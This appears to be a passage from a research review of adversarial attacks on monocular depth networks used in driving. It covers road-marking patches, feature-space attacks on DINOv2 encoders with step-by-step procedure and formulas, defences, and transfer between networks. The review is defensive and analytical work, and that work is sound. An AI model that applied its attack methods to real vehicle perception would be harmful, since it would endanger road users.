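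Supervised networks are even harder to judge as a group. The average shift for AdaBins and GLPN was 1.115, but AdaBins' shift was 4.6 times as large as GLPN's. GLPN's shift was close to those of the two foundation models, so a network doesn't need training on many datasets to do well in this test.

The overall average, which Liu and colleagues give as 1.507, also depends heavily on DPT. Without it, the other seven networks average 1.08.

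Where DPT belongs is uncertain. Its citation suggests a DINOv2 encoder but doesn't identify the trained network, and Liu and colleagues tell us only that each of their networks learned from KITTI or from a mixture of datasets. If this one learned from a mixture, it is a foundation model like MiDaS. If it learned from KITTI's lidar labels, it is a supervised network with a large pretrained encoder. The choice changes the ranking completely:

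| DPT counted as | Self-supervised average | Supervised average | Foundation-model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a foundation model | 1.511 | 1.115 | 1.766 |
| a supervised network | 1.511 | 2.239 | 0.405 |
| neither | 1.511 | 1.115 | 0.405 |

Self-supervised networks are the most fragile group only if DPT is left out. If DPT is included, whichever group contains it is the most fragile, and self-supervised networks come second. The median is less sensitive to one extreme network. Even with DPT included, the median for foundation models is 0.497, compared with 1.123 for self-supervised networks. However, the median of three networks is just the middle network's result.

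The three self-supervised networks are also the only three that the paper classes as convolutional, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture. The convolutional three average 1.511 and the other five average 1.505, but this similarity is a coincidence, as the five range from 0.313 to 4.488.

One of the five, AdaBins, has a convolutional encoder and a small transformer after the decoder. Moving it to the convolutional group changes the averages to 1.591 for convolutional networks and 1.424 for transformers. Leaving out DPT as well lowers the transformer average to 0.403. So DPT alone determines how both the architectures and the training signals compare.

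It is also unclear how much these numbers would change if someone repeated the optimisation. In the paper's checklist, the researchers say they don't consider statistical significance important in their experiments. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the variation. They optimised patches for one type of obstacle at a time, which should make each patch at least as effective on that type as a general patch. Specialising on pedestrians nearly doubled the shift on pedestrians for GLPN, from 0.649 to 1.188, but specialising on cars reduced the shift on cars for Depth Hints, from 0.941 to 0.657.

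The result for Depth Hints may have dropped because the specialised patches had fewer training pictures or because the optimisation stopped at a poor solution. Either way, a change in the optimisation moved one network's result by 30%, so the gap of about 20% between Depth Hints and ManyDepth in the main test is weak evidence that one is more robust than the other. GLPN's good result is also less certain than it looks, because its shift under specialised pedestrian patches was as large as that of Depth Hints (1.178).

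Among the three networks with the lowest shifts, the effect weakened for MiDaS and Depth Anything when there was a gap between the patch and the obstacle, but stayed fairly strong for GLPN. The three networks may therefore resist the attack for different reasons.

### Why DPT and Depth Anything differ ninefold

DPT's average shift was nine times as large as Depth Anything's. If DPT really has a DINOv2 encoder, as Depth Anything does, the encoder type alone can't explain the gap. The cause could be differences in the networks' size or training, the attack settings, or the units of their outputs.

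The number of steps is probably not the main cause. DPT and MiDaS both got the longer optimisation, but DPT ended with the largest shift and MiDaS with the smallest. The extra steps might still account for part of the gap between DPT and Depth Anything.

The effect of the camouflage weight is harder to assess. The weight was 100 for DPT and the three self-supervised networks, and 50 for MiDaS, AdaBins, GLPN and Depth Anything. A heavier weight should restrict the attack more, but the same weight can have different effects on different networks because the attack term in the loss uses the network's raw output. DPT's higher weight is therefore not enough to show that it was easy to fool despite a stricter limit.

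Suppose an attack doubles an obstacle's predicted depth in two networks, from 12 to 24 in one that outputs metres and from 0.12 to 0.24 in one that outputs numbers between 0 and 1. The attack term changes by 12 for the first network and by 0.12 for the second, while the camouflage terms are the same size for both. Camouflage therefore counts 100 times as much, relative to the attack, for the second network. The optimisation would mostly make the patch look like a road marking, and the second network would seem robust. Liu and colleagues may have halved the weight for four networks to compensate for something like this, but they give no reason.

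Output conversion could produce the whole ninefold difference by itself. Depth Anything predicts disparity, which is large for near objects, whereas the attack loss assumes that larger values mean greater distance. The paper doesn't describe how it converted one to the other. Suppose the disparity scale runs from 0 to 1 and an attack lowers an obstacle's disparity from 0.4 to 0.067. The relative shift then depends on the conversion:

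| Conversion to depth | Before | After | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 divided by disparity | 2.5 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 1 minus disparity | 0.6 | 0.933 | 0.56 |

Both conversions give far objects larger values, so a picture of either map would look reasonable. Subtraction also limits the shift, because even if the attack removed all of this obstacle's disparity, the value could only rise from 0.6 to 1, a shift of 0.67. This limit could explain the low shifts of MiDaS and Depth Anything, which were designed to predict disparity. But there is no direct evidence that the researchers used subtraction, and GLPN also had a low shift although it predicts depth. If the researchers used raw disparity without converting it, an increase in the output would mean that the obstacle appeared nearer, the opposite of what they intended.

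Depth Anything may also be genuinely more robust. Its training images were far more varied than KITTI's, and a network trained only on KITTI might depend more on the road. To measure how much of the gap remains under equal conditions, one could attack both networks without the camouflage terms, use the same number of steps, and convert every output to depth in the same way.

### Does the order repeat under other attacks?

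Researchers have tested several other physical attacks on some of the same networks. Cheng and colleagues (2022) put patches on cars, pedestrians and traffic barriers. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) covered whole vehicles with a repeating pattern in the driving simulator Carla and tested it on 6,124 images.

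In *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) added ordinary-looking objects, such as a traffic cone or a pile of leaves, to street scenes. They used a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many steps, and steered each step towards doubling the predicted depth of a nearby road user. They also repeated the road-marking attack, using 459 KITTI scenes.

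In *BiTAA*, Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025) altered a digital car model made of small coloured blobs. In one test, they optimised the car to fool object detectors, then measured how much this increased the error of three depth networks.

These studies used different measures, so the values in the table can be compared only along each row.

| Attack | Measure | Monodepth2 | Depth Hints | ManyDepth | Depth Anything | DPT |
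|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road marking, Liu and colleagues | relative shift | 2.485 | 1.123 | 0.924 | 0.497 | 4.488 |
| Road marking, repeated by Chen and colleagues | relative shift | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.04 | – |
| Four generated objects, Chen and colleagues | relative shift | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 | – |
| Patch on a car, Cheng and colleagues (2022) | error in metres | 16.84 | 15.23 | 6.31 | – | – |
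| Pattern over a whole vehicle, Zheng and colleagues | error in metres | 12.75 | 10.31 | 6.78 | – | – |
| Car altered to fool detectors, Zhang, Zhou and Yin | rise in relative error | 11.6% | – | – | 18.0% | 21.8% |

In each of the first five rows, Monodepth2 is the easiest to fool, followed by Depth Hints and then ManyDepth. The order is the same for relative shifts, so ManyDepth's unknown scale doesn't explain it. Monodepth2's result was 2.7 times ManyDepth's in both the original road-marking test and the test with patches on cars.

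ManyDepth also uses earlier frames, so if a test alters only the current frame, ManyDepth still has an unaltered view of the same scene. This could make it look more robust than it would be on a real road, where the patch would appear in every frame.

The order is less certain in individual tests. Cheng and colleagues (2022) also tried patches in fixed positions. On a car, Monodepth2 had the largest error in all nine positions. On a traffic barrier, ManyDepth had a larger error than Depth Hints in four of six positions and the same error in the other two. In the earlier PGD results, Monodepth2 and Depth Hints also switched order when the budget increased.

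A smaller depth error doesn't necessarily make a system safer either. When Cheng and colleagues (2022) passed the depth maps to an object detector that works on 3D points, the detector missed the car in 98% of scenes with ManyDepth, 95% with Monodepth2 and 93% with Depth Hints. With 100 scenes, these differences could easily be chance, but ManyDepth's much smaller depth error did not protect the detector.

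Depth Hints seems especially sensitive to how well the attacker searches. Chen and colleagues compared their way of steering the diffusion model with three alternatives. The shift for Depth Hints was 0.46 with their own method, but only 0.11 and 0.07 with two of the alternatives. Those were the lowest shifts among the five networks, compared with 0.18 and 0.14 for Depth Anything. Cheng's group had seen the same thing with an older method for placing patches. A study that used only one of these weaker methods would have ranked Depth Hints as the most robust network.

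Zheng and colleagues included a fourth self-supervised network, RobustDepth, which trains on simulated bad weather. Its error was only 2.24 metres, and they credit the weather training. However, the four networks had the same order when the vehicle was covered in a random pattern that was not designed to fool anything:

| Pattern on the vehicle | Monodepth2 | Depth Hints | ManyDepth | RobustDepth |
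|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, error in metres | 3.07 | 2.83 | 1.09 | 0.24 |
| Optimised, error in metres | 12.75 | 10.31 | 6.78 | 2.24 |
| Optimised divided by random | 4.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 9.3 |

RobustDepth's error increased the most relative to the random pattern. The network may ignore surface patterns better than the others, as its training was meant to ensure, or its output may be on a smaller scale, which would shrink every error in its column. Dividing the errors by each network's prediction for the clean vehicle would show which explanation is right.

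There is less evidence on foundation models. Depth Anything's predictions shifted less than those of the three self-supervised networks in all three rows that include both. With one generated object, the difference was tiny, at 0.12 compared with 0.14 to 0.17. With four objects, the difference was larger, at 0.29 compared with 0.43 to 0.59. The attack aimed only to double the predicted depth (a shift of 1). This probably keeps the results closer together than in the road-marking attack, which had no upper target.

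Chen and colleagues say that all their networks were trained on KITTI, but the original Depth Anything was not. They may have used a version fine-tuned on KITTI's measured depth. In that case, the result would be about a supervised network built on a foundation model, and they would not have needed to convert disparity to depth. Depth Anything was also the only transformer they tested, so its architecture could explain the result.

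When Chen and colleagues repeated the road-marking attack, the four networks tested in both studies ranked in the same order, but the shifts were far smaller. Monodepth2's fell from 2.485 to 0.31, and Depth Anything's from 0.497 to 0.04. Differences in the scenes probably explain much of the drop. Liu and colleagues pasted each obstacle directly behind the patch, whereas Chen and colleagues used road users already in the images, including parked cars and pedestrians at the roadside. Compressing the images as JPEG files may also have weakened the patches by removing fine detail. Chen and colleagues also had less reason to tune the attack carefully, because it was competing with their own method. The size of the danger is therefore much less certain than the ranking of these four networks.

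The order is reversed in the last row of the large table. Monodepth2 was the least affected network, whichever of three detectors the car was designed to fool. DPT-Large, a version of the network from 2021, was the most affected on average. This is weak evidence about attacks on depth because no depth network was used in the optimisation. The percentages also depend on each network's accuracy before the attack.

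Another result in the same paper makes the reversal harder to interpret. When Zhang, Zhou and Yin attacked depth and detection together, the average relative error rose from 0.188 to 0.199, or about 6%. Their attacks on detectors alone raised it by 17% on average, even though one would expect an attack aimed partly at depth to damage depth more. The paper doesn't explain this.

None of the later studies included AdaBins, GLPN or MiDaS, so the results for the two supervised networks, AdaBins and GLPN, still come only from the road-marking study. Nobody has repeated the attack on the DPT model whose depth estimates shifted so much.

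Of the networks in these studies, He and colleagues tested their scratched-lens attack only on Monodepth2, and they tested no foundation model. The other attacks aimed at depth all tried to make objects appear farther away, and Monodepth2 was usually the easiest self-supervised network to fool. The scratches could also make cars appear nearer. A network that resists one kind of error may not resist the other, so the order in the table could change if attackers tried to make a car brake for no reason.

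## Do large pretrained encoders protect foundation models or expose them?

Depth Anything held up fairly well against road patches, but depth networks built on the same kind of encoder do badly when an attacker adds faint noise to the whole image. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) changed each pixel by at most 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, the scale used for all perturbation budgets below. This raised the RMSE of a DINOv2 depth network from 0.55 to 6.41 metres in indoor scenes, where most things are only a few metres away. Broad pretraining does not make a depth network safe, and a public encoder also helps attackers. Noise that disturbs the encoder's features damages the depth estimates even if the attacker knows nothing about the depth head, the part that turns features into depth. Larger encoders have not proved clearly safer than smaller ones, though the depth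 tests cover only two sizes.

### Reasons to expect protection or exposure

DINOv2's training gives some reason to expect protection. It builds on DINO, an earlier encoder trained to produce matching outputs for two altered versions of the same image. An encoder trained this way has to ignore many changes that don't affect what a picture shows, and DINOv2 was trained on far more images than DINO.

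The resulting network is quite resistant to ordinary image damage. When Belousov and colleagues compressed the test images as JPEG files, the depth error rose only from 0.55 to 0.57 metres. Removing colour raised it to 0.59 metres, and blurring raised it to 0.65. But an attacker searches for the most harmful change, and random alterations during training will almost never include it. For classifiers, *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) found no significant difference under white-box attack between transformers trained with DINO and those trained on labels.

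Large pretrained encoders may expose foundation models to attack because many developers download the same encoder, freeze its weights and train only a small head for their own task. The smallest DINOv2 encoder, ViT-S, has about 21 million parameters and describes each image patch with 384 numbers. A linear head that predicts one depth from these and another 384 numbers describing the whole image has 769 parameters. An attacker who has the encoder but not the head therefore knows nearly all of the network's weights, and could train a substitute head on public depth data.

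Linear heads are still a standard way to test encoders. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a newer encoder, frozen and tested this way, reduced RMSE on KITTI by 0.278 metres from DINOv2's 2.624 metres. The test used clean images, so it does not measure robustness to attacks.

### How to attack features without knowing the task

A feature-space attack needs only the encoder. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, used one called EmbedAttack. For depth, it works like this:

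1. Pass the clean image through the encoder and store the features of every patch.
2. Add random noise of up to 8 to each pixel value. The search can't start from the clean image, because the distance between the two sets of features is zero there and gives no useful gradient.
3. Pass the noisy image through the encoder and measure how far its features are from the stored ones. Move every pixel by 2 in the direction that increases this distance, and clip any total change larger than 8.
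4. Repeat the third step until it has run 20 times, then give the image to any system that uses the encoder.

In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert_2$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $x$ the clean image and $\delta$ the noise. The formula contains no depth labels and no head. For comparison, Kowalczuk and colleagues also ran DepthPGD, an ordinary PGD attack on the depth output, which needs both.

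The two attacks can favour very different noise. Suppose the head computes the depth at a patch as $w \cdot z + b$, where $z$ is the vector of features. If the noise changes the features by $\Delta z$, the depth changes by

$$\Delta d = w \cdot \Delta z = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert \Delta z\rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta z$. The feature attack makes $\lVert\Delta z\rVert$ large and ignores the angle. In 384 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.05 with $w$, so most of a large feature change could be wasted. Real feature changes aren't random, so this is a rough guide, but it shows why an attacker gains from knowing the head.

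Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked the direction of the feature vector instead of its distance from the original. They subtracted the average features of many images from both the clean and attacked features, then minimised the cosine similarity between the two. The subtraction matters because some encoders produce features that all point in roughly the same direction. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions.

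To compare this attack with one designed for a particular task, Pulfer and colleagues defined its relative efficiency:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{score under feature attack} - \text{clean score}}{\text{score under task attack} - \text{clean score}}$$

A value of 100% means that the feature attack does as much damage as the task-specific one. Attacking the patch features of DINOv2 ViT-S reached 100% for classification and 97% for segmentation, which labels every pixel. By contrast, the classifier still labeled 40.6% of images correctly under noise designed for segmentation. The main experiments also cover image retrieval, captioning and answering questions about images, but not depth.

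### What the attacks do to depth

The depth results come from Kowalczuk and colleagues, who trained a linear head on each frozen encoder using NYUv2. They tested DINO with ViT-B (about 86 million parameters) and DINOv2 with both ViT-S and ViT-B. They also considered two other self-supervised encoders, SimCLR and SimSiam, but the features were too poor for good depth estimates. The table gives the RMSE in metres, and the last column applies the relative efficiency formula to depth.

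| Encoder | Clean | Feature attack | Depth attack | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-B | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 57% |
| DINOv2, ViT-S | 0.49 | 1.54 | 2.60 | 50% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.74 | 36% |

An attacker who ignores the head can thus double or triple the depth error, but does only about a third to a half of the damage possible with full knowledge. Depth seems less exposed to feature attacks than classification or segmentation, but some of that difference may come from how each task is measured. Classification accuracy can't fall below zero, so two attacks of very different strength may both reduce it to zero and look equally effective, whereas depth error has much more room to grow.

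The two ViT-B rows are the closest thing here to a test of broad pretraining. DINO learned from ImageNet, while DINOv2 learned from a larger collection that includes it. DINOv2 was more accurate on clean images but had a much larger error under the depth attack, 2.74 metres compared with 1.79. Under the feature attack the two were almost equal. This counts against the idea that broad pretraining makes features harder to disturb. But broad pretraining may not have caused DINOv2's larger error, because DINOv2 also has an extra training objective and uses slightly smaller patches.

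The depth attack in this benchmark was probably weaker than it could have been, because of its loss. Part of that loss is a variant of the logarithmic training loss by Eigen and colleagues:

$$L_{\mathrm{pixel}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_i g_i^2 - \frac{0.85}{T^2}\Bigl(\sum_i g_i\Bigr)^2}$$

Here $g_i$ is the log of the predicted depth minus the log of the measured depth, and $T$ is the number of pixels. (The paper prints the last sum without the square, presumably by mistake.) If an attack multiplies every depth by the same factor, every $g_i$ equals some $c$, and this part of the loss is only $0.39|c|$. If $g_i$ is $c$ at half the pixels and $-c$ at the other half, it is $|c|$. The rest of the loss compares depth gradients and is unaffected by uniform rescaling. The loss therefore gives the attack little reward for making a whole room look farther away, although this would greatly increase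 the RMSE.

Belousov and colleagues maximised the RMSE directly, which may largely explain why they reached 6.41 metres with a budget of 3, while DepthPGD reached only 2.60 metres with a budget of 8 on the same encoder. They also took 50 small steps instead of 20 large ones, and their depth head was different, since its clean error was higher. If most of the 6.41 metres came from a change of scale, aligning the prediction with the measured depth would hide much of the damage. The paper doesn't report aligned errors.

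Silva and colleagues took their figures for a direct attack on depth from Kowalczuk and colleagues, so the two papers share a single measurement of that attack. EmbedAttack also did more damage than Silva and colleagues' own feature attack with the same budget. The attention attack was slightly weaker than EmbedAttack on ViT-S and slightly stronger on ViT-B, so attention is not clearly the better target for depth.

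The networks in the table all combine a frozen encoder with a simple head. Depth Anything continues to train its encoder and has a DPT decoder, which combines features from several layers. Either difference could make it more or less fragile than they are.

### Does fine-tuning the encoder protect it?

If a developer retrains a public encoder, noise computed on the public copy may stop working. Pulfer and colleagues tested this on classifiers with DINOv2 encoders. Their attack on the encoder's features cut accuracy to 0.2% when the classifier used the original encoder. Under the same attack, accuracy was 10.4% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and 92.4% after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. An attack on the classifier's output gave similar accuracies of 4.4%, 5.0% and 92.0%, respectively.

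None of these studies repeated the test for depth. Depth Anything would be an interesting case because its training changes all the encoder's weights, which should help, but an extra loss term keeps the features fairly close to those of DINOv2, which might preserve the weakness. The answer matters less for Depth Anything, whose complete weights are also public, than for a company that trains a private depth network from a public encoder.

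Full fine-tuning also does not protect against an attacker who obtains the new weights. Adversarial noise computed on the original encoder may fail only because fine-tuning changed the gradients, and the new encoder may be just as easy to attack directly.

### Why hardening the features did not harden depth

Adversarial training could in principle make the shared encoder itself more robust, so that every system using it would benefit. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried this with DeACL, a method that researchers had previously tested on classification. It starts from an ordinary encoder $f$ and trains a hardened copy $f_R$ by minimising

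$$L = d\bigl(f_R(x), f(x)\bigr) + 2\,d\bigl(f_R(x_{\mathrm{adv}}), f_R(x)\bigr)$$

where $d$ measures how much two sets of features differ in direction, and $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is an attacked image. The first term keeps the features useful by holding them near the originals. The second pulls the features of the attacked image towards those of the clean one. No labels are involved, so the method is not tied to classification by design.

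They hardened the DINO encoder on ImageNet and trained a new depth head for it. This reduced the error under the feature attack from 1.28 to 0.92 metres. Under the depth attack, where the attacker knows the head, the error fell only from 1.79 to 1.71 metres. The error on clean images rose from 0.61 to 0.68 metres.

The paper's tables only partly support the abstract's stronger conclusion that such hardening significantly degrades both clean and robust performance on other tasks. Besides the rise in depth error, clean segmentation scores fell on all three datasets. But under attack, depth performance improved slightly, and the only score that got worse was for segmentation of Cityscapes, a dataset of street images, which fell from 0.06 to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. Accuracy on STL10, a classification dataset drawn from ImageNet, rose from 0% to 23%, and the other scores under task-specific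 attacks barely changed.

One likely reason for the failure is that DeACL penalises feature changes in general, whereas a depth attack needs only a change along $w$. The hardened encoder's features could change much less overall and still change enough in that direction. A simpler explanation is that DeACL trained with an attack budget of 4, while the tests allowed 8. Longer training seems unlikely to help, because most of the benefit came in the first 10 of 100 epochs. Cheng and colleagues had much more success hardening the whole of Monodepth2 on depth itself, which suggests that robustness has to be trained for the task. Kowalczuk and colleagues also suggest hardening for each intended task.

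Another option is to leave the encoder alone and clean the image first. A diffusion model can add a little noise to the image and then remove it, which may also remove the attacker's noise. In tests by Belousov and colleagues, this reduced the error under PGD from 6.4 to 1.4 metres. When the attacker included the same step in the attack, the error rose again to 6.1 metres. Adding much more noise kept errors under attack to about 1.1 metres or less, but it raised the error on clean images from 0.55 to 0.79 metres.

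In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) then tried Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which rounds each colour to a few levels and passes the rounding errors on to neighbouring pixels. With three levels, the clean error was 0.59 metres and the error under PGD was 0.64. The error was still 0.87 metres under SIA, an attack that averages gradients over many altered copies of an image so that the noise will survive such filters. Adding blur reduced the SIA error to 0.80 but raised the clean error to 0.68.

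These numbers may overstate how well the filter protects. Rounding has no useful gradient, so an attacker who knows about the dithering has to approximate one. Belousov and colleagues designed such an attack, but it did no better than plain SIA against dithering with blur, with an error of 0.79 metres. However, the attack as they describe it doesn't account for the blur, even though blur is easy to differentiate. Dithering at every step also made their attack almost useless against an undefended classifier, raising its accuracy under attack from 0.39% to 91.61%, which suggests that the gradient approximation is poor.

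The defence in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* shifts the image by a few pixels in every direction, encodes each copy, moves the features back into place and averages them. Shifts of up to one pixel give nine copies, so averaging would reduce the effect of the attacker's noise to about a third if the noise affected each copy independently. For depth estimation, the method recovered up to 68.3% of the accuracy lost to the attack, measured by squared relative error.

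### Does the size of the encoder matter?

Comparing networks from different families can't show whether large pretrained encoders protect foundation models or expose them. In the benchmark by Kowalczuk and colleagues, the larger DINOv2 encoder had a larger error under the depth attack than the smaller one, DINOv2 ViT-S. But the DINO ViT-B encoder, which is about four times as large as DINOv2 ViT-S, had a smaller error, 1.79 metres compared with 2.60. DINO and DINOv2 are trained differently, and that difference outweighs any effect of size here. Comparing MiDaS with Depth Anything would be even less informative, because they also differ in decoder and depth labels.

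The table shows results for the four sizes of DINOv2, including ViT-L, which has about 300 million parameters, and ViT-g, which has about 1.1 billion. Retrieval and segmentation scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better, while lower is better for depth error. The segmentation scores come from *Robustness Tokens* (2025).

| Test | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth error in metres, depth attack (Kowalczuk and colleagues) | 2.60 | 2.74 | – | – |
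| Depth error in metres, feature attack (Kowalczuk and colleagues) | 1.54 | 1.29 | – | – |
| Depth error in metres, attention attack (Silva and colleagues) | 1.50 | 1.35 | – | – |
| Retrieval score, feature attack (Pulfer and colleagues) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Segmentation score, feature attack (*Robustness Tokens*) | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

For depth, ViT-B did somewhat better than ViT-S against attacks that ignored the head and slightly worse against attacks that used it. The angle in the earlier formula could explain this. A larger encoder has more features (768 per patch instead of 384), so a change chosen without using the head may be less likely to line up with the directions that matter for depth. An attacker who knows the head can target those directions. Pulfer and colleagues likewise think small encoders are easier to attack because their feature space has fewer dimensions.

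ViT-L and ViT-g appear only in the rows for other tasks, where every size failed badly. Belousov and colleagues measured the depth error of ViT-L in 2025, and at 0.42 metres it was the most accurate of their three encoders on clean images, but they attacked only ViT-S. On retrieval, ViT-g kept a little more of its performance than the others, though it still fell from 85.2 to 7.4. This small advantage may not come from size, because the smaller DINOv2 encoders were trained to imitate ViT-g and so also differ from it in how they learned.

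Encoder size seems to matter more once a defence is in place, but the studies disagree on whether larger encoders are more robust. Neither study's result is much evidence about depth. With three-level dithering, retrieval scores under SIA were 72.0 for ViT-S, 82.8 for ViT-B and 88.9 for ViT-L, perhaps because the dithering pattern disrupts larger encoders less. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), which tests defect detection in product images, found that ViT-S was the most robust to PGD with a different defence. It suggests that small changes grow as they pass through a larger encoder's additional layers.

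The depth results in this section all come from DINO or DINOv2 encoders with simple heads, so they don't show how complete recent networks, including Depth Anything V2, Metric3D, UniDepth and Depth Pro, would respond to attack. Depth Anything V2 would suit a test of how model size affects robustness, because it comes in several sizes with the same type of decoder. Marigold, which produces depth maps by diffusion, would be harder to test fairly, because the attacker needs gradients through a series of denoising steps.

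## Do perturbations made for one depth network fool another?

Perturbations made for one depth network usually did not fool another in the few experiments so far. Noise that rescaled one network's depth estimates for a whole scene did not rescale those of a network with a different design, and road patches had almost no effect on networks they were not made for. Patches on cars sometimes transferred better. One made for Depth Hints caused 70% as much error in Monodepth2 as a patch made for Monodepth2. Wherever these studies identify both networks in a pair, both began as self-supervised networks, so the results can't show whether attacks transfer between self-supervised, supervised and foundation-model networks.

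### What an attacker gains from transfer

An attacker can mount a white-box attack on a system that uses the public weights of Depth Anything unchanged. A carmaker that trains its own network can keep the weights secret, so an attacker who can't steal them has to query the network or transfer perturbations made for another one.

Transfer also determines how many people one attack endangers. Every car in a lane encounters the same road patch, so a patch that transferred well could threaten cars from every manufacturer, while one that works on a single network threatens only the cars that use that network. Wong and colleagues cite the lack of transfer and the time needed to compute the noise as reasons their attack is not yet dangerous in practice.

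A small calculation shows what transfer requires. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of an object's predicted depth in the surrogate $A$ and the target $B$. The attacker changes each pixel value by the full budget in the direction given by the sign of $g_A$. For small changes, the effect on $B$, as a share of what a white-box attack on $B$ would achieve, is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i g_{B,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{A,i})}{\sum_i |g_{B,i}|}$$

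If all pixels matter equally to $B$, and the two gradients have the same sign at a fraction $p$ of them, then $\rho = 2p-1$. Agreement at half the pixels, as expected by chance, produces no transfer, and agreement at 60% produces only a fifth of the white-box effect. In practice some pixels matter more than others, and the formula weights them by their importance to the target, so an attack may transfer well from $A$ to $B$ but badly from $B$ to $A$.

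### Noise that rescales a scene

Wong and colleagues tested whether perturbations transfer among three self-supervised networks. Monodepth and Monodepth2 both use two-dimensional convolutions and similar losses, but Monodepth has a larger encoder (ResNet50) than Monodepth2 (ResNet18). PackNet uses three-dimensional convolutions and a different loss, and learns metric scale from the camera's speed. The researchers computed noise that made one network predict a scene 5% or 10% nearer or farther away, then gave the perturbed image to another network.

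Noise did not transfer between PackNet and either Monodepth or Monodepth2. Between Monodepth and Monodepth2, it transferred somewhat at the smallest budget, 0.002 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, but less as the budget grew, even though a larger budget allows a stronger attack. The researchers suggest that the noise overfits to the surrogate. The fixed target may contribute to this overfitting. Once the attack can move the scene by 10%, it uses any further budget to match the target depth map more exactly, and those details probably depend on features specific to the surrogate.

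The test was also strict, because it measured how close the second network's prediction came to the chosen depth map. Noise that made the prediction badly wrong in some other way would have counted as a failure. The results therefore show that an attacker can't choose what an unknown network will predict, but they are weaker evidence that the attacker can't make its predictions wrong.

In the same study, the researchers also optimised a single perturbation against Monodepth and Monodepth2 together. It fooled both networks as well as separate perturbations did, at every perturbation budget. They suggest that attacking a set of likely networks together may produce perturbations that transfer to any network. But this attack used the gradients of both networks, so it was a white-box attack on each. The researchers did not test whether the joint perturbation transfers to a network left out of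 the optimisation, such as PackNet.

They also conclude that the two networks share a space that is vulnerable to attack. Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation. They added together the perturbations computed separately for each network, and at the smallest budget the sum fooled both almost as well as the originals did. If each perturbation does little to the other network, their effects simply add up:

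$$f_A(x+v_A+v_B) \approx f_A(x) + g_A\cdot v_A + g_A\cdot v_B, \qquad g_A\cdot v_B \approx 0$$

An image of 640 by 192 pixels has 368,640 colour values, more than enough for two unrelated attacks. The sum of the two perturbations worked less well at larger budgets, where this approximation is less accurate. The sum can also be up to twice as large as the budget, unless the attacker clips it. Joint optimisation can correct for interference between the perturbations, so it can succeed even if the networks share no weakness.

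*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* includes a similar joint attack, with one patch optimised for both Guo and colleagues' network and Lee and colleagues' network. Like a patch made for Guo's network alone, it made that network predict the chosen depth. The study shows that one printed patch can work against two known networks, but an attacker who doesn't know the target network would need the patch to work on one it wasn't optimised for.

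### Why a shared reliance on the road did not help

The road-marking attack seemed a good candidate for transfer, because Liu and colleagues had found that all eight of their networks relied on the road. They made patches on surrogates, such as DPT, and tested them on other networks. They also tried three methods meant to improve transfer. An ensemble attack optimises the patch against several surrogates at once. Gradient skipping ignores the gradients that pass through some parts of the surrogate, and gradient regularisation limits extreme gradients. Both gradient methods are meant to make the patch depend less on one network's peculiarities.

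The table gives the mean relative shift in the obstacle's predicted depth. The same attack produced a mean shift of 1.507 when each patch was tested on the network it was made for.

| Obstacle | Basic attack | Ensemble | Gradient skipping | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Cars | −0.023 | −0.014 | −0.018 | −0.023 |
| Roadblocks | −0.067 | −0.064 | −0.046 | −0.041 |

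Pedestrians appeared about 1% farther away, while cars and roadblocks appeared slightly nearer, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. None of the three methods made a useful difference. Some of the shifts for cars and roadblocks got smaller, but they were still in the wrong direction.

The ensemble result matters most here because it tests an idea that Wong and colleagues proposed but did not try on an unseen network. The ensemble failed, but larger or more varied ones might still work. Gradient skipping and gradient regularisation come from work on transformer classifiers, so they may suit depth networks or convolutional targets less well.

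Liu and colleagues don't list the target networks or give results for each pair, so we can't tell whether attacks transferred better between similar networks than between dissimilar ones. An average shift near zero could also hide real effects, since a patch that made an obstacle appear 30% farther away to one network and 30% nearer to another would average out to zero. Reporting the absolute shift for each pair would reveal such effects.

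The patches carried over to new obstacles. A Monodepth2 patch optimised only for cars produced a shift of 2.442 on cars, 1.909 on pedestrians and 3.284 on roadblocks. A patch can therefore exploit something general about how one network uses the road and still be ineffective against another, even if both use the road.

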